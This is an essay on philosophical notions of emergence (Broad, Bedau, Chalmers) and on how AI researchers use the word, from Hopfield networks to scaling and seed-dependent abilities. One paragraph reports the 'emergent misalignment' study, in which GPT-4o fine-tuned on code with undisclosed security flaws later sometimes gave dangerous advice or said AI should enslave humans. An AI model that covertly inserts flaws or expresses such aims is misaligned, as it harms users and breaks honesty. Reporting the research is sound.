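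Suppose pain is, by definition, a state that typically results from tissue damage and typically causes avoidance. If neuroscientists found that a certain neural state has these causes and effects in humans, we could deduce from the definition that anyone in that neural state is in pain. A physical duplicate of our world would then have to contain pain as well. If a similar definition works for seeing red, the colour-blind scientist can deduce that someone is seeing red. A physicalist can then say that when the scientist finally sees red herself, she learns a new way to recognise a brain state she already knew about.

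The reply depends on whether the definition is adequate. Kim, though a critic of emergentism, did not believe that anyone could define pain and other felt qualities by their causes and effects. Such a definition seems to leave out how pain feels. Physicalists who accept such definitions have to say that they leave nothing out, and some argue that certain apparent features of consciousness are illusions. Neither thought experiment refutes these physicalists, because each starts from the intuition that they reject.

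### Qualities without effects

Even if experience is strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, it may have no effects, so Chalmers treats downward causation as a separate question. To pose it, he changes what the unlimited reasoner knows. A reasoner who knows where every particle is throughout history doesn't need to predict where particles will go, so Chalmers instead gives the reasoner only the low-level laws and the starting conditions. Downward causation would occur if some high-level arrangements had consequences that those laws don't cover, leaving the reasoner unable to work out what the particles do next.

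Chalmers finds downward causation coherent but knows of no clear example. His best candidate comes from quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, a system's wavefunction, the mathematical description of its state, changes smoothly under Schrödinger's equation except during a measurement, when it jumps. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement, but if a measurement requires some high-level arrangement, the law for the jump is a case of downward causation. Some physicists and philosophers have proposed that consciousness triggers the jump, which would make it both a new quality and a new cause, but Chalmers considers the matter wide open.

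If consciousness has no effects, it is compatible with causal closure, and the exclusion argument does not apply to it. But the felt quality of a pain then seems irrelevant to explaining why anyone believes they have it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Macdonald and Macdonald think that a test for emergence should require more than non-deducibility, because emergentists claim that emergent properties have genuine causal powers. O'Connor and most of the British emergentists do claim this, but Chalmers does not.

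### Chalmers's note of 1990

Chalmers had tried to define weak emergence long before the workshop. As a graduate student he posted *Thoughts on emergence* (1990) to an internet discussion group on the philosophy of AI, and he later attached it to the 2002 draft as an attempt to refine the notion. Its four core examples are the Game of Life, evolution, an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, and connectionist networks, in which "cognitive" behaviour comes from many simple units that switch on when their input passes a threshold.

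Chalmers holds that in all four cases we can deduce the emergent properties from the low-level ones, though this may be very difficult and require knowing the starting conditions. So he sets aside the idea that emergent properties are inexplicable, except perhaps for consciousness. He also sets aside the idea that a property is emergent whenever the whole has it and the parts don't, which is roughly Bedau's nominal emergence, because filing cabinets and decks of cards would then have emergent properties. He concludes that emergence is "a psychological property", which depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce.

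He then offers two definitions he prefers. Under the first, emergence occurs when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. This includes a connectionist network and excludes an ordinary business program, whose complexity the programmer put there. But it also excludes the operating system, because its design is complicated. Under the second, broader definition, emergence occurs when a system designed according to certain principles has interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. This includes the operating system's figure of 35 users, which nobody aimed for.

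Whether a property is emergent then depends on which goals we consider. Evolution has no designer, but we can treat it as if it had one. Intelligence is emergent if the goal is for genes to copy themselves, but not if the goal is to produce intelligent organisms. Networks are a harder case because, as Chalmers remarks, their designers hope that complex high-level properties will appear. Taken literally, the definition excludes any ability the designers hoped for. His example works better if we ask what the designers specified, which in a network is only the low-level mechanism.

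### Where the two vocabularies differ

Bedau and Chalmers both distinguish weak from strong emergence, but they can classify the same case differently. The size of the doubling bacterial population after 20 generations may surprise even someone who knows the rule. That would make it weakly emergent for Chalmers but not for Bedau, since it can be calculated without simulating each generation. A conscious quality that nobody could deduce from the physical facts and that had no effects would be strongly emergent for Chalmers. For Bedau it would be neither strongly emergent, because it has no causal powers, nor weakly emergent, because no simulation yields it.

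| | Bedau | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak emergence | We can derive the property from the micro facts, but only by simulation | The phenomenon is unexpected given the low-level principles |
| Strong emergence | The property supervenes on the parts and has irreducible causal powers | We cannot deduce the phenomenon from low-level truths, even in principle |
| Can one thing be both? | No | Yes, usually |
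| Surprising result with a short formula | Not weakly emergent | Weakly emergent |
| Non-deducible conscious quality with no effects | Not strongly emergent | Strongly emergent |

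## What AI researchers have meant by "emergent" (1982 to 2026)

In 1990, Chalmers chose connectionist networks as one of his core examples of emergence. These are now usually called neural networks, because their units are loosely modelled on nerve cells. The physicist John Hopfield had already used "emergent" in the title of a 1982 paper, "Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities". AI researchers have since applied the word to other things, and they have not always made the same comparison when doing so.

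### A collective property of simple units

Hopfield took the idea from physics, as the philosopher Vladimír Havlík recounts in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). In a magnet, many interacting atoms form stable magnetic regions. Hopfield wondered whether many simple neurons might also form stable patterns, and whether those patterns could do something useful, such as store memories.

His neurons are either on or off, and every pair has a connection. To store a pattern, we strengthen the connection between any two neurons that are in the same state in that pattern, and weaken it between any two in different states. The neurons then update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up the strengths of its connections to the neurons that are on, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. If we start the network from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it often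 settles into the complete pattern.

Hopfield was comparing a whole with its parts, as the philosophers do. Retrieving a memory is at least nominally emergent in Bedau's sense, because a single neuron has no memory to retrieve. Whether it is also weakly emergent depends on which fact we want to derive. Hopfield defined a quantity he called energy, which no update can increase. Energy cannot fall forever, so we know without a simulation that the network must eventually settle. But we may have to run the network to find out which memory a particular damaged pattern leads to.

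Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, argues for returning to this sense. Wei trained a grid of cells to decide whether an arithmetic expression is well formed. The cells all followed one learned rule and responded only to nearby cells. Although only one cell received a training signal, the rest of the grid organised itself into a pattern that resembles the chart a standard parsing algorithm fills in. After training on expressions of up to 12 symbols, the grid classified expressions of 1,000 symbols perfectly, as long as they had no nested brackets. Language models would not qualify as emergent under Wei's conditions, because their attention mechanism connects distant words directly.

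### Behaviour that nobody designed

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) calls a system's behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". According to the paper, more of the behaviour of AI systems has become emergent over the field's history. Programmers once wrote out how to do a task, and then machine learning let them supply examples instead. With deep learning, they no longer had to specify which features of an image or sentence matter. The language model GPT-3 could even pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, an ability its makers had neither trained it for nor expected.

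This definition compares what a system does with what its makers specified, much as Chalmers's 1990 definition compares it with the designer's goals. The definition is very broad, since even a network trained on labelled photographs to recognise cats has an implicitly induced ability, although someone trained it to do that. The description of GPT-3 is narrower because it also requires that nobody trained for the behaviour or anticipated it.

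The phrase "emergent misalignment" uses the narrower sense. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced it in 2025 after training GPT-4o further on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The behaviour is emergent, regardless of the model's size, because the training examples contained nothing like it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) also reports that narrow training can produce broad misalignment.

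### Abilities that appear with scale

Most AI researchers now use the definition that Wei, Tay and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They measure size by the computation used in training or by the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Performance stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972).

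One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example. Its makers suggested that the model's design or training objective might explain this. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

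*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed by Berti and colleagues equate emergence with abilities that appear suddenly as models or their training data grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition.

On this definition we compare two different systems, a small model and a large one, whereas Bedau and Chalmers compare two levels of the same system. Havlík illustrates the difference by imagining that people had only ever built large models. Those models would be exactly as they are now, but we could not call any of their abilities emergent in the scale sense, because there would be no small models that lacked them.

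### Three-digit addition and the choice of metric

Ganguli and colleagues give a well-known example in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

These figures no longer hold for newer models. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three-digit sums that involve no carrying, and the models scored between 98.5% and 100%. Wei and colleagues had expected thresholds to change, for instance with better training data. The jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters occurred in one family of models and did not establish a minimum size for learning to add.

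*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come from how researchers score answers. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Suppose its chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^L, which stays close to zero until p is fairly high and then climbs steeply.

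We can apply this to the GPT-3 figures by treating each digit of a three-digit answer as a token. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is about one doubling, and going from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four, with no GPT-3 model in between. The share of correct digits rises no faster per doubling in the second interval than in the first, so it shows no sudden leap.

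Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

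Some jumps remain when models are scored on a continuous measure. Du and colleagues report in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on two multiple-choice benchmarks, models began to improve only once their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This was true even when the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the correct answer.

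The dispute is about the shape of a curve drawn through several models. Settling it would not show how any one model's ability is related to its neurons. Schaeffer told HAI, Stanford's AI institute, that there is no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His results do not bear on that question, because he compared models with each other rather than with their parts.

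### The philosophers' tests

We have to apply the philosophers' definitions to a single model. For the largest GPT-3 model, we can treat the micro level as its artificial neurons, with their fixed connection strengths, or weights, and the arithmetic each neuron performs. The macro property is that the model gets 80% of three-digit additions right.

The addition test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used numbers below 1,000, so there are only a million possible sums. Anyone who had the weights could fix the worked examples in the prompt, calculate the model's most probable answer to every sum, and count the correct ones. The accuracy is therefore deducible, so it is not emergent in Broad's sense or strongly emergent in Chalmers's. There is also no reason to think it has the irreducible causal powers that Bedau's strong emergence requires.

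The ability to add is weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense. Someone who knew only that the neurons do simple arithmetic, and that training had adjusted them to predict the next token, would hardly expect the model to add. The ability would have been just as unexpected if accuracy had risen steadily with model size.

Bedau's weak emergence is harder to assess, because there are two processes we might have to simulate. One is running the finished network, where the question is whether we can derive the model's success at addition from its weights without working through its calculations. Baeumel and colleagues found something like a short cut in newer models, where largely separate groups of neurons handle the units, the tens and the hundreds. While a model was working on 347 + 231, the researchers replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512, which has a sum ending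 in 3. The predicted result is therefore 573 instead of 578.

This description isn't exact. In the language model Llama 3 8B, the replacement produced the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. If the description were exact, and if we could derive it from the weights, we would not need to run the model on every sum. Without carrying, only 55 pairs of digits can occur in a column, so checking those pairs in each of the three columns would be enough. The model's ability to add would then not be weakly emergent.

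The other process is training, which starts from random weights. At each step, a computer measures how badly the network predicted some text and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. In Bedau's terms, the rule for changing the weights is the microdynamic, while the starting weights and the sequence of training texts are external conditions. Deriving the finished model's ability by simulation means training the model. Havlík suggests "realisation" would be a better word for this than "simulation".

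Nobody has a method for working out from the starting weights and the training text, without running the training, that the trained model will be able to add. The ability may well be weakly emergent with respect to training, though someone could still find a shortcut. Researchers can often extrapolate a model's average error from smaller models, but they rely on patterns found by observation, and Bedau does not count these as derivations. So an ability could improve smoothly with size, and therefore not be emergent for Wei and colleagues, but still be weakly emergent for Bedau.

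Havlík cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the outcome of training as much as drawing all the starting weights again at random. This makes it unlikely that the exact final weights can be predicted without running the training. It is weaker evidence that we can't predict whether a network will learn to add, because networks with very different weights can all learn addition, and a coarse property like this may be predictable even when the exact weights are not.

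### Broad's "other wholes"

The closest classical parallel to Wei and colleagues' definition is probably Broad's clause about other wholes, though they do not make the comparison themselves. That clause lets someone trying to deduce a whole's properties study its parts in other combinations. Small models are other combinations of the same kinds of parts as large ones. A researcher who could not predict PaLM's score on Word in Context from smaller models had to test PaLM itself, much as Broad's chemist had to examine silver chloride itself.

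The parallel fails because someone who extrapolates a curve has only the test scores of the smaller models, while Broad's archangel has complete knowledge of the parts and of how they are arranged in the new whole. For PaLM, that would include every weight. Since the rules for artificial neurons are the same in small and large networks, the archangel could learn them from a small network and then calculate what PaLM would answer. PaLM is therefore like Broad's clock, whose behavior a person can predict without ever having seen a clock.

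### Recent proposals

Havlík goes further than Bedau. He holds that a detailed description of each neuron's activity would not, even in principle, let us satisfactorily deduce how a network generalises. But he grants that a network with fixed weights is deterministic and always gives the same output for the same input. If so, its answer to any prompt follows from the prompt, the weights and the rules for the neurons. The random choices that language models often make when producing text do not support his claim, because Bedau would count their outcomes among the external conditions.

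Havlík could reply that no list of answers, however long, explains the general pattern behind them. That is a reasonable point about understanding, but it does not show that the deduction is impossible. Much of what he says about networks, including his appeal to Bedau's phrase "underivability except by simulation", supports only weak emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergent" for cases where a network performs a task well and has also formed new, compressed internal representations that explain how it does so. Their example of such compression is fluid dynamics, which predicts a flow from quantities such as pressure without following each molecule. They do not require sudden improvement. They ask for internal evidence because training adjusts every weight individually to fit a huge body of human text, so good performance alone does not show any new internal organisation.

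This proposal again compares two levels of one system. Berti and colleagues adopt it, and note that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. Addition partly meets the standard. The digit groups affect the answer in the expected way, but in Llama 3 8B they contain on average about 60% of the neurons of the relevant type in each layer, which is not much compression. The proposal also conflicts with Bedau's. If we could derive a compressed description from the weights and it predicted the answers exactly, it would be a short cut, and the ability would no longer be weakly emergent.

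*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence for observers with limited computing power. "Epiplexity" measures how much structure such an observer has to learn to predict some data as efficiently as possible. The definition compares two observers, one with far more computing time than the other, as they predict a system that a rule changes step by step. The process is emergent if both need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs more than the other to predict many steps, by a margin that grows without limit as the system gets larger.

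The Game of Life illustrates the idea, though Finzi and colleagues have not proved that it meets the definition. An observer with enough time can run a short program that applies the birth-death rule repeatedly, while an observer with less time has to learn about blocks, gliders and what happens when they collide. In an experiment with a simpler, one-dimensional system, the researchers found that networks with little computing power learned more such structure as their power increased. Once they had enough power for working through the steps to become the better method, the amount of structure they learned fell abruptly.

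This kind of emergence depends on how much time the observers have, unlike Bedau's weak emergence. In that respect the definition is closer to Chalmers's 1990 note, though it uses a limit on computation where Chalmers used an observer's interests. The definition applies to the process that generates the data, so it is not enough by itself to determine whether a language model's ability to add is emergent.

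### Abilities that depend on the random seed

Most scaling curves show only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models at each size. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly.

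The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A curve with only one model per size could still jump if one model happened to fail and the next succeeded. The models still split into successes and failures when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the metric alone does not explain the split. Models below a minimum size never succeeded, so there was also a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

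*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. In a single model, the ability appeared abruptly during training, when parts of the network called attention heads began to pick out the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of the most important heads into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

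The unpredictability in these experiments comes from not knowing enough about the starting point. If we know only a model's size, we can at best give the probability that it will acquire the ability. But the process is deterministic, because the same seed, data and arithmetic would produce the same model again. Broad's archangel could work out the result. Bedau's criterion is whether we can get from the seed to the outcome without training the model. Copying the attention patterns does not let us do that, because the researchers had to take them from later in the same training run.

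The results suggest asking how often models of a given size acquire an ability that appears with scale, instead of whether they have it. Researchers can estimate this frequency for small models by training many copies, but that costs too much for the largest models, so they may have only a single run as evidence.
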